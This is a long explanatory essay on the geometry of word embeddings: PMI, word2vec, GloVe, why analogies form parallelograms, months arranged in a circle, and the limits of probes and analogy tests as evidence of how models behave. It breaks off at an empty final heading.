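# The geometry of word embeddings and what it tells us about how models behave

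## What is a word embedding, and what does it mean to call a concept a direction?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word inside a computer program. Every word in the vocabulary gets a list of the same length, typically between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from a large body of text. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in space. Words that people use in similar ways end up close together, so "dog" lies nearer to "cat" than to "chair".

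In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported the best-known fact about these spaces in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and got a vector very close to the one for "queen". Nobody had labelled any word as male, female or royal. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and this is the basic sense in which gender is a direction in the space.

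So far this result is about a table of numbers. Whether it helps predict how a system built on that table will rank job applicants or finish a sentence depends on where the numbers come from and how much we claim when we call a concept a "direction".

### Counting neighbours

Word embeddings rest on an idea from the 1950s, when the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Linguists now call this the distributional hypothesis. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi", which means water spinach. A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees that ongchoi is good with garlic, good over rice, and has leaves that go with salty sauces, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda,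 2026) explains that modern methods reverse Harris's claim, which goes from meaning to use, and infer a representation of meaning from a record of use.

The simplest record is a count. Two words co-occur when one appears near the other, for instance within four words on either side. Jurafsky and Martin give these co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
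| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is already a crude word vector. To compare two rows, one can multiply them entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the dot product:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

The dot product is large when both vectors have large numbers in the same places. It is also large when a word is merely common, since common words have big counts everywhere. Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length |v| is the square root of v · v:

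cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine between "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, and between "digital" and "information" it is 0.996.

Raw counts have another weakness. Nearly every word co-occurs with "the", and this says little about any of them. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for it by asking how much more often two words occur together than chance would give:

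PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

An earlier draft of the same textbook's chapter, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, works through an example with a slightly larger table of 11,716 co-occurrences. "Cherry" accounts for 486 of them and "pie" for 512, so the two would co-occur about 21 times by chance. They actually co-occur 442 times, roughly 21 times as often, which gives a PMI of 4.38. "Information" and "data" co-occur 3,982 times, but both are so common in this table that about 3,730 co-occurrences would be expected by chance, and their PMI is only 0.09. A negative PMI means that two words co-occur less often than expected by chance. Negative values are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous, and many researchers replace them with zero.

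### How word2vec and GloVe learn their vectors

A count vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, which means tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. The methods that made embeddings popular produce short vectors with few or no zeros. These work better in practice, though Jurafsky and Martin say the reasons are not fully understood.

Word2vec is a software package that came out of Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced its skip-gram model, which learns vectors by guessing which words appear near a given word. Later that year Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added a cheap way to train it, negative sampling. Together they work like this:

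1. Give every word two vectors of random numbers: a target vector, used when the program is guessing that word's neighbours, and a neighbour vector, used when the word appears near some other target.
2. Move through the text one target at a time. In "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with "apricot" as the target and a window of two words on each side, the true neighbours are "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a".
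3. For every true neighbour, draw a few noise words at random from the vocabulary, such as "matrix" and "Tolstoy".
4. Take the dot product of the target's vector with each neighbour's or noise word's vector, and squash it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
5. Nudge the numbers so that the probability goes up for "jam" and down for "matrix" and "Tolstoy". Then move on, and repeat over the whole corpus.

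In symbols, for a target w, a true neighbour c and k noise words n₁ … nₖ, training pushes up the quantity

log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)

The size of each nudge depends on the error. If the program gives "jam" a probability of 0.95, the vector for "apricot" moves only slightly towards the vector for "jam". If it gives 0.1, the move is eighteen times larger. Mikolov and his co-workers found that 5 to 20 noise words suit a small dataset and 2 to 5 a large one. They drew noise words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat better chance of being chosen than raw frequency would. The classifier's guesses matter only for training, so at the end one discards the classifier and keeps the target vectors as the embedding.

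GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, developed at Stanford, starts from the full table of co-occurrence counts instead of reading through the text pair by pair. Its motivating example is "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, it is 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratio therefore picks out the words that separate ice from steam and mutes the rest. Pennington and his co-authors wanted differences between word vectors to encode these ratios, and since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, they arrived at the condition

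wᵢ · w̃ₖ + bᵢ + b̃ₖ = log Xᵢₖ

Here Xᵢₖ is the number of times word k appears near word i, wᵢ and w̃ₖ are their vectors, and the two b terms are adjustable constants that account for how common each word is. Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the equation for "ice" leaves (w_ice − w_steam) · w̃ₖ on the left, apart from those constants. Training adjusts all the vectors to minimize the squared errors across the table. It leaves out empty cells and, because the counts for rare pairs are noisy, gives those pairs less weight than common ones.

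According to Jurafsky and Martin, Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec implicitly fits a table of PMI-like weights, so the two methods are closer than they look. Explanations of the king–queen pattern start from this result.

### An analogy worked by hand

The offset method solves a puzzle of the form a : b :: c : ? by computing b − a + c and returning the word whose vector is nearest to the result, usually by cosine. Take an invented space with two dimensions, in which the first number happens to track royalty and the second gender:

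man = (1, 3), woman = (1, 1), king = (5, 3), queen = (5, 1)

The puzzle man : king :: woman : ? gives

king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 3 − 3 + 1) = (5, 1)

which is exactly "queen", with a cosine of 1. The runner-up is "king" itself at 0.94, ahead of "woman" at 0.83. In a real embedding the sum never lands exactly on a word, and the nearest vector is often one of the three that went into the question. Mikolov and colleagues therefore discarded the question words from the search, a rule that matters a good deal for how much the test proves.

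The four points form a parallelogram, because adding (0, −2) takes you from "man" to "woman" and also from "king" to "queen". A direction is a line through the space along which some concept varies. A word's position along that line is the dot product of the word's vector with a vector of length 1 pointing that way. Along (0, 1), "man" and "king" both score 3, and "woman" and "queen" both score 1.

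Gender is the second number in the list in this toy example only because of how the axes were drawn. Rotating the whole picture by 45 degrees moves "man" to (−1.4, 2.8) and "woman" to (0, 1.4), so the step between them changes both numbers, but every dot product, cosine and analogy stays the same. Trained embeddings are generally like the rotated picture. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* compares the coordinates to positions in interstellar space, which have meaning only in relation to other points. This is why people call a concept a direction rather than a dimension.

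Real directions are also approximate, and it must be clear what they represent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that calling a concept a direction has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the data used to test it. The survey uses gender as an example. One research group studied whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences about nurses. Both groups called what they found gender, but evidence for one finding is not evidence for the other.

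### Static tables and running models

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which means each word has the same vector in every sentence. "Bank" has one vector, whether it refers to a riverbank or a lender.

A large language model starts with a similar table and uses it to process a text and compute a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. In rough outline, a transformer, the standard design, first looks up each input token in a table of token embeddings, which holds 4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3, a model from Meta. Boleda describes this table as, in effect, the model's lexicon. Each token's vector then passes through a dozen to a hundred or more layers, and each layer adds something to it, including information from earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. When "bank" follows "pond", its activation can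 carry the riverside sense, although its row in the table has not changed.

The model produces its output using the unembedding matrix, a second table with one vector per token. Many models reuse the input table here. The model takes the dot product of its final activation h with each vector to give every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "queen" and "king" are single tokens with output vectors u_queen and u_king, the gap between their scores is h · (u_queen − u_king), so moving h in the direction u_queen − u_king raises the score of "queen" relative to "king". The effect of a direction in an earlier layer has no such simple formula, because later layers can amplify what they receive, transform it or leave it unchanged.

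A static embedding is a table of vectors and has no behaviour of its own. Ranking, translating or recommending requires a system that uses the vectors, and very different systems can use the same table. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a tool which uses embeddings to search for programmers might wrongly mark down documents with women's names. If a spelling corrector used the same vectors, the association between gender and programming may never affect its output.

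Researchers evaluate embeddings in two ways. Intrinsic evaluation tests the vectors themselves, for example by the share of analogies solved or by how closely the cosines between vectors match people's ratings of word similarity. Extrinsic evaluation measures how well a complete system that uses the embeddings performs a task. Jurafsky and Martin consider extrinsic evaluation more important, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

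### Readable, used, predictive

When someone says they have found a direction for a concept, they may be making any of three claims, and much of the disagreement over embedding geometry comes from confusing them.

The weakest claim is that the concept is readable, meaning that one can decode it from the vectors. The usual tool is a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a set of learned weights and adds a constant. For example, *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a blog post about the token embeddings of a language model, reports that a simple linear regression recovers the number of characters in a token from the token's vector. Adding a fixed step to the vector takes you from a three-letter token to a four-letter one, and adding the same step again takes you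 to a five-letter one.

A model uses a direction if its output depends on that direction. To test this, one can delete the direction, or add to it while the model runs (a form of steering), and see what changes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) counts a quantity as readable if a linear decoder beats chance, and as causal only if an edit along the same direction shifts the answer by more than matched control edits do. A reader of the blog post tried such edits on pythia-70m, a small language model that tends to place line breaks so that lines stay about equally wide. Doing this seems to require information about how long tokens are, but removing the length direction from the embeddings, or adding to it, had almost no effect on the line breaks. The post's author replied that in another model, editing the direction had a large effect on ending lines after 80 characters. Both suspected that a model may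 store length along more than one direction. If so, the result shows only that pythia-70m can place line breaks without this direction, and the model may still use length.

The gap appears in other models too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and that a probe will detect these as readily as anything else. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models on relations between a category and its members. Linear methods could decode the relations in all four, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only weak control over the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that deleted the information a probe had found. In those experiments, the probe's accuracy was a poor predictor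 of how much the deletion hurt the model's performance.

The most demanding claim is that a direction is predictive, meaning that it forecasts behaviour on new inputs in real use. Suppose an engineer measures the length direction in a model that nobody has yet tried on a certain kind of file, writes down where the model will break lines, and then checks the forecast against files that customers actually send. If the forecast beats what the engineer would have guessed without looking inside, the direction is predictive. Evidence of use does not settle this. A hard push along a direction may change the output in an experiment even though something else decides the matter in ordinary text. (Strictly, a direction could also forecast without being used, as a barometer forecasts rain without causing it. The three claims rise in how much they promise about behaviour, and each needs its own test.)

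A finding is actionable if it leads someone to make a decision or change they would not otherwise have made, with a result that can be checked. The term follows Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who add in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the decision must serve some purpose beyond interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models. They grade findings on two scales. Concreteness is how exactly the work specifies what to do, from a remark that it might inform safety research to full instructions. Validation is how strong the evidence is that doing it helps. The engineer's forecast would score well on both if it led the firm to fix the model before release and the formatting errors then fell. People disagree about whether researchers should judge interpretability by this standard, and Orgad and colleagues defend exploratory work that recommends no action yet.

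## Why do word analogies form parallelograms?

Word2vec trains on pairs of words that occur near each other, not on analogies, yet king − man + woman ends up close to "queen". Explaining this requires showing how counts of neighbouring words lead to vectors that form parallelograms. How the counts relate to dot products between vectors has been fairly clear since 2014. It took longer to explain how those dot products lead to parallelograms, and people still disagree about how closely real text meets the conditions for this.

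### What word2vec fits

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products the skip-gram model with negative sampling settles on. Take one target word w and one neighbour c. Over the whole corpus, the classifier meets this pair #(w, c) times as a true pair. It also meets it as noise, about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times, where # counts occurrences, |D| is the total number of pairs and k is the number of noise words per true neighbour. The part of the training objective that involves this pair is therefore

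#(w, c) · log σ(w · c) + k · (#(w) #(c) / |D|) · log σ(−w · c)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to w · c is zero, which happens when

σ(w · c) / σ(−w · c) = #(w, c) |D| / (k #(w) #(c))

The left side equals e raised to the power w · c. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So the best dot product is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real rather than noise. "Cherry" and "pie", in the small table from the previous section, co-occur 442 times, against 21 expected by chance. With k = 5, training would include about 106 noise copies of the pair. The odds are then 4.2 to 1, and the best dot product is ln 4.2, or 1.43. (This is the PMI, which comes to 3.04 in natural logarithms, minus ln 5. All logarithms from here on are natural.)

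Multiplying word2vec's target vectors by its neighbour vectors approximately reproduces a table of PMI − log k, with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Levy and Goldberg called this implicit factorization because word2vec never builds the table.

The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires vectors with very many dimensions. With only a few hundred dimensions, some dot products must differ from their best values. Frequent pairs count for more in the objective, so the errors fall mostly on rare pairs. On Wikipedia, Levy and Goldberg found that vectors with 1,000 dimensions came within 6 to 7.4 percent of the best possible value of the objective, while vectors with 100 dimensions and k = 5 fell 39 percent short. The extra weight on frequent pairs may also matter for analogies. When Levy and Goldberg factorized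 a similar table with equal weight on every cell, the resulting vectors did worse on analogy questions, and they conjectured that the equal weighting was the reason.

### The ratio condition

GloVe's designers had already suggested what a parallelogram needs, extending their example of "ice" and "steam". For every word x in the vocabulary, it should be true that

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

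where p(x | king) is the probability of finding x near "king". This is plausible at first sight. As Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, spell out, both ratios should be above 1 for "he" and "Henry", below 1 for "she" and "Elizabeth", and close to 1 for "food".

The route from this condition to a parallelogram is short. The difference between two PMI values for the same x is the logarithm of a ratio, because the overall frequency of x cancels:

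PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = log [ p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ]

Write cₓ for the vector that x has as a neighbour, its context vector. By Levy and Goldberg's equation, the left side is also a difference between two dot products with cₓ, and log k cancels too:

cₓ · (king − queen) = log [ p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ]

Suppose "he" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Then king − queen and man − woman both have a dot product of ln 4, or 1.39, with the context vector of "he". If the ratios match in this way for every x, then

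cₓ · [ (king − queen) − (man − woman) ] = 0 for every x

The vector in square brackets is at right angles to every context vector, so it must be zero if the context vectors span the space. Hence king − queen = man − woman, or equivalently king − man + woman = queen. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves this for vectors that reproduce the PMI table perfectly, and also shows the converse, that an exact parallelogram implies matching ratios.

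Real vectors do not reproduce the table perfectly, and real ratios do not match for every word. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI values, the dot products were off by 17 percent on average. The expression that decides an analogy contains six dot products, and the best answer usually scores only slightly higher than the second best. Errors that large could easily exceed this difference, so we need to explain why the offset method works as often as it does.

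### Three explanations and the objections to them

Arora and colleagues start with a simplified story about how text comes about. A "discourse vector" represents what the text is about at a given moment, and it drifts slowly and at random. At each step a word appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v), where c is the discourse vector and v is the word's own vector. Neighbouring words therefore share almost the same topic. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, a property called isotropy, one can average over all possible topics and get

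log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

Here d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. Subtracting the two single-word terms from the joint term leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ (v_w · v_w′) / d. This is close to Levy and Goldberg's result, but it doesn't require vectors with a very large number of dimensions.

The same evenness explains how analogies survive the errors. Each word in the vocabulary supplies one noisy equation about the vector king − queen. Arora's team had a vocabulary of 68,430 words, and a typical vector has perhaps 300 unknown coordinates. Solving so many equations for so few unknowns averages out most of the noise, as in ordinary regression. By their theorem, the relative error falls to roughly √(d/n) of its original size, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the size of the vocabulary. With these numbers, that is about a fifteenth.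 This would also explain why vectors with fewer coordinates often do better on analogies.

Ethayarajh and colleagues object that word vectors are not spread evenly, citing experiments by Mimno and Thompson on skip-gram embeddings. Arora's team had partly anticipated this objection. Their noise argument needs only a weaker, overall evenness that allows clusters of related words, and their own vectors passed tests for it. I think a bigger limitation is that they assume the ratio condition holds, apart from noise.

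 They explain why errors do not destroy the parallelogram, but not why the ratios match in the first place.

Ethayarajh and colleagues make no assumption about how the vectors are spread. They work from the lengths of the parallelogram's sides, and translate those lengths into a statistic of the text that they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

Under their assumptions, the higher the csPMI of two words, the closer their vectors. The king–queen analogy is then exact when csPMI(king, queen) equals csPMI(man, woman), csPMI(king, man) equals csPMI(queen, woman), and the four vectors lie in one plane. When they tested 14 types of analogy in Wikipedia, the offset method was less accurate for types whose word pairs varied more in csPMI (a correlation of −0.70). The method also seems to work better for pairs that co-occur often. It solved 95.4 percent of analogies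 between common countries and their capitals, which co-occur a median of 3,436.5 times, but only 9.2 percent of those between countries and their currencies, which co-occur a median of 19 times.

These results also depend on other assumptions. The vectors must reproduce the PMI table exactly, every word must be equally likely to turn up in its own neighbourhood, and the context vectors must be a scaled copy of the word vectors. The condition that the four points lie in a plane is also necessary. Allen and Hospedales (2019) pointed out in *Analogies Explained* that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. If you fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, the sides keep their lengths, but the shape is no longer flat.

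Allen and Hospedales prefer to start from paraphrase. "King" paraphrases the pair {man, royal} if the words around "king" follow the same distribution as the words around places where "man" and "royal" appear together. On their account, the king–queen analogy works because {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}. They derive an equation with explicit error terms:

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

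The dependence error arises because the words within each pair are not statistically independent. Each pair contributes a matching part to this error, and the two parts may cancel. The log k terms cancel because each pair contains two words. The derivation doesn't assume that vectors are evenly spread or that word and context vectors are interchangeable. It does assume that any small set of words has some chance of appearing together, and that reducing the number of dimensions in the vectors roughly preserves their sums.

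Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16 percent of the word pairs that the explanation needs for a standard set of analogies appeared together within a window of five words. Vectors trained with the same window still solved analogies at the usual rate. For each pair that did appear together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million candidate pairs by how closely they paraphrased it. In most categories, the pair that should have been its paraphrase ranked, on average, millions of places down the list.

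Allen and Hospedales foresaw the problem of missing pairs and limited their analysis to windows and corpora large enough to avoid it. This does not help much because the vectors that needed explaining came from a small window. Their algebra is still correct, but Fournier and Dunbar's ranking is strong evidence against the idea that analogies succeed because the paraphrase error is small. Fournier and Dunbar also doubt that the four words of an analogy lie in one plane, as Ethayarajh's theorem requires, because offsets such as king − queen and man − woman are only weakly parallel in real embeddings.

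### Words as bundles of attributes

None of this explains why the ratios should match. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation based on an idea from psychology, that a list of features can characterize a word, such as masculine or feminine, royal or not, and noun or adjective. They also reject the picture of evenly spread vectors, because it implies that the main dimensions of the PMI table are all equally strong, and in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely.

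In their model every word has d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others, by multiplying the chance rate by a factor of its own:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × f₁ × f₂ × … × f_d

In the simplest, symmetric case, an attribute has two values, and half of all words have each value. The factor is then 1 + s if words i and j agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they disagree, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the attribute affects which words appear near each other.

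"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so every other factor cancels in p(x | king) / p(x | queen). The ratio is therefore (1 + s)/(1 − s) if x is masculine and the inverse if x is feminine. "Man" and "woman" also differ only in gender, so they give the same ratio, as the ratio condition requires.

Take a vocabulary of four words and two attributes, gender with s = 0.5 and royalty with s = 0.8. "Man" and "woman" disagree on gender and agree on royalty, so they co-occur at 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times the chance rate. The full table is:

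| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| woman | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| king | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| queen | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

PMI is the logarithm of these numbers, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so each attribute makes a separate contribution. An attribute contributes ln(1 + s) when two words agree and ln(1 − s) when they disagree. One can write both cases as δ + γab, where a and b are the words' values (+1 or −1) and

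γ = ½ ln [ (1 + s) / (1 − s) ]

δ = ½ ln (1 − s²)

For gender, γ is ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55, and for royalty it is ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. The two δ terms add up to −0.65 for every pair of words, so we can ignore them when comparing words. The rest of the PMI is ±0.55 ± 1.10, where the first sign is plus if the two words agree in gender and the second is plus if they agree in royalty.

The embedding has to produce these values as dot products. Giving each word the coordinates ±√γ does it, with √0.55 = 0.74 for gender and √1.10 = 1.05 for royalty:

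man = (−0.74, −1.05), woman = (0.74, −1.05), king = (−0.74, 1.05), queen = (0.74, 1.05)

As a check, man · woman = −0.55 + 1.10 = 0.55. Adding back −0.65 gives about −0.1, which is the logarithm of 0.9, the entry in the table. The analogy is

king − man + woman = (−0.74 + 0.74 + 0.74, 1.05 + 1.05 − 1.05) = (0.74, 1.05)

which is exactly "queen". In the hand-drawn example of the previous section, someone had chosen axes for royalty and gender. Here they come out of the co-occurrence table. Other values of s would stretch or squash the rectangle, but its corners would still meet. The same is true with more attributes, and also when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other.

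English does not fit this model exactly. "Queen" often appears near "bee", and "woman" does not, so the ratios for "bee" will not match. Korchinski and colleagues also mention words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. Many words have no gender, so they extended the model to allow a neutral value. The contrast between the two poles remained, and an extra dimension separated neutral words from the rest.

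### Why logarithms work better than raw counts

An embedding can also be fitted to the raw table, without taking logarithms. Write g and r for one word's gender and royalty, and g′ and r′ for the other's. Multiplying out the two factors gives

(1 + 0.5gg′)(1 + 0.8rr′) = 1 + 0.5gg′ + 0.8rr′ + 0.4(gr)(g′r′)

The last term behaves like a third attribute, the product of gender and royalty. It is +1 for "man" and "queen" and −1 for "woman" and "king", so it adds a coordinate of ±√0.4, or ±0.63. On this coordinate, king − man + woman is −1.90, while "queen" is +0.63. The sum now lies closer to "king" (a distance of 1.90) than to "queen" (2.53). Taking logarithms fixes this by removing the product term.

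Keeping only the strongest dimensions fixes the raw version here, because it drops the one with strength 0.4, but this stops working when there are many attributes of different strengths. The product of two strong attributes, say 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, is larger than a single weak attribute of 0.5, so keeping all of the real attributes means keeping some mixtures too.

Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They built embeddings with increasing numbers of dimensions from both the raw table and its logarithm, adding a small constant first so that empty cells had a logarithm. They then tested the embeddings on 19,544 analogies, such as hand : hands :: rat : rats, which Mikolov's team had compiled in 13 families, and counted how often the nearest vector was the right word. The logarithmic version did better than the raw one throughout, and its accuracy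 levelled off as they added dimensions. This result is consistent with the model and helps explain why methods such as GloVe, which fits logarithms of counts, work well. It is weaker evidence that words are bundles of independent attributes, since other models might make the same prediction.

### Why analogies survive when the word pairs are deleted

An embedding can apparently pick up the relation between "king" and "queen" without sentences that contain both words. In 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed such sentences for every pair with that relation, including man–woman and actor–actress. Korchinski and colleagues recount that the analogies persisted.

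The attribute model explains this. What places "king" on the masculine side is its co-occurrence with every other gendered word in the vocabulary, such as "he", "Henry" and "beard", and its co-occurrence with "queen" is one entry among thousands. With N words the table has N² entries, and deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes just N of them. The strength of the gender dimension grows in proportion to N, while the disturbance grows at most in proportion to √N. For 256 words that is roughly 16 against 256, and the gap widens as the vocabulary grows. (In the four-word example, where the deleted entries make up a quarter of the table, the argument would fail.)

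When Korchinski's team blanked out the matching pairs in the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell. In simulations, they deleted pairs along the strongest or the weakest attribute, and the analogies remained perfect once the embedding had one dimension per attribute. Accuracy fell only when the vectors had very many dimensions, because the extra ones began to fit the changes made by the deletions. Random noise had much the same effect. Analogies still worked when errors typically changed each entry by a factor of two or three, and when the team combined milder noise with the removal of 85 percent of the words, which leaves about 2 percent of the table.

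Filtering out sentences that contain two particular words is therefore a poor way to keep the relation between them out of an embedding, because their co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary will usually restore it.

### Why the months form a circle

Gender in this model has two values, but many concepts vary continuously or in a cycle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between them along such a continuum or cycle. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount leaves their association unchanged. The months come close to this in Wikipedia, where January and February co-occur about as strongly, relative to their frequencies, as November and December.

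To see why this produces a circle, place the months 30 degrees apart, so that month i has the coordinates (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ). The dot product of two months is

cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

which depends only on the interval. It is 0.87 for any two neighbouring months, including December and January, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart, and −1 for January and July. If PMI followed this curve exactly, a circle would reproduce it exactly.

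The real curve is not a perfect cosine. Karkada and colleagues found that association falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. But any symmetric curve that repeats every year is a sum of cosines that complete one, two, three or more cycles a year, and each of them contributes a circle of its own. For the exponential curve, when there are many evenly spaced points, the size of the nth circle is proportional to

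√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. The size shrinks as n grows, so the once-a-year circle dominates, and a plot of the two strongest dimensions shows the months in a ring. The faster cycles appear as ripples when one plots more dimensions.

The same mathematics gives an open, rippled curve for historical years, because they do not repeat in a cycle. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest dimensions vary slowly across the map. The states are unevenly spaced, so the prediction requires a numerical calculation, and its agreement with the embeddings is qualitative. Similar shapes also appear inside large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

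The team also removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, then built 1,000-dimensional vectors from what was left. The months, excluding "May" because it is also a verb, still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

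This suggests that the symmetry comes from the season, a hidden variable that affects many words at once, much as gender does in the attribute model. Suppose each word i is most common at time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g peaks at zero. The co-occurrence of words i and j, averaged over the year, then depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ. Deleting the 12 × 12 block of co-occurrences between months hardly disturbs the symmetry.

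### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the result to other kinds of symmetry. In mathematics, a group is a set of moves that one can combine and undo, such as shifting the calendar by some number of months or rotating a sphere. If every move in a group leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the group determines which basic shapes the embedding can contain, and the text determines how large each one is. These shapes are sines and cosines for a cycle such as the months, and for a sphere they are spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on its surface.

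The paper tests this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The moves are transposition, which shifts a chord up or down, and inversion, which mirrors it and swaps major with minor. A co-occurrence table perfectly symmetric under these moves accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the real one. The positions it predicted matched the chord embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98 and reproduced the circle of fifths. The match was looser for stars and other celestial objects in four astronomy books, with an average cosine of 0.55. The paper attributes this to the small sample of about 131,000 tokens, and an idealized simulation of that size gave comparable accuracy.

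### From text to geometry, and from geometry to behaviour

These theories predict the shape of the vectors from the statistics of a text. Before training anything, someone with a corpus could use them to predict that the months will form a ring or that a relation will survive filtering, and then check. But the equations don't describe the behaviour of a system that uses the vectors.

Two calendar assistants could have the same ring of months but use different methods to find the month five months after November. One could move around the ring, while the other looks up the answer in a stored list. We couldn't tell which was which from the co-occurrence table. Karkada and colleagues similarly distinguish research on how such geometry arises from research on how a model's parts combine to produce its behavior.

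## How much do analogy tests prove?

A high score on analogy questions is weaker evidence that an embedding contains parallelograms than it seems, because the standard test discards the three question words and returns the nearest word that remains. Researchers treat the program's answer as evidence of where the vectors lie, but the program can answer "queen" to man : woman :: king : ? even when "king" is closer to the point it computed. The exclusion rule looks harmless because a person solving the analogy wouldn't answer "king" either.

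Four invented vectors show how much the rule can matter:

man = (1.0, 0.0), woman = (0.8, 0.4), king = (3.0, 0.5), queen = (2.6, 1.6)

The offset method gives

king − man + woman = (3.0 − 1.0 + 0.8, 0.5 − 0.0 + 0.4) = (2.8, 0.9)

The point king − man + woman has a cosine of 0.989 with "king", 0.988 with "woman", 0.971 with "queen" and 0.952 with "man", so "queen" is the third-nearest word. It wins because the rule removes the three question words and leaves nothing else. A correct answer is more informative in a real vocabulary, where "queen" would have to beat many thousands of other words. Even then, it shows that "queen" is the nearest word outside the question, which is a weaker claim than king − man + woman ≈ queen.

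Failing without the rule doesn't prove much either. In this example, the step from "man" to "woman" is (−0.2, 0.4) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (−0.4, 1.1). They point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, but the first is less than half as long, so the sum stops short of "queen" and is still closer to "king". The method can also succeed with the rule when it uses the wrong direction. Reversing the step gives king + man − woman = (3.2, 0.1), and after the exclusions the answer is still "queen".

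### What is left without the offset

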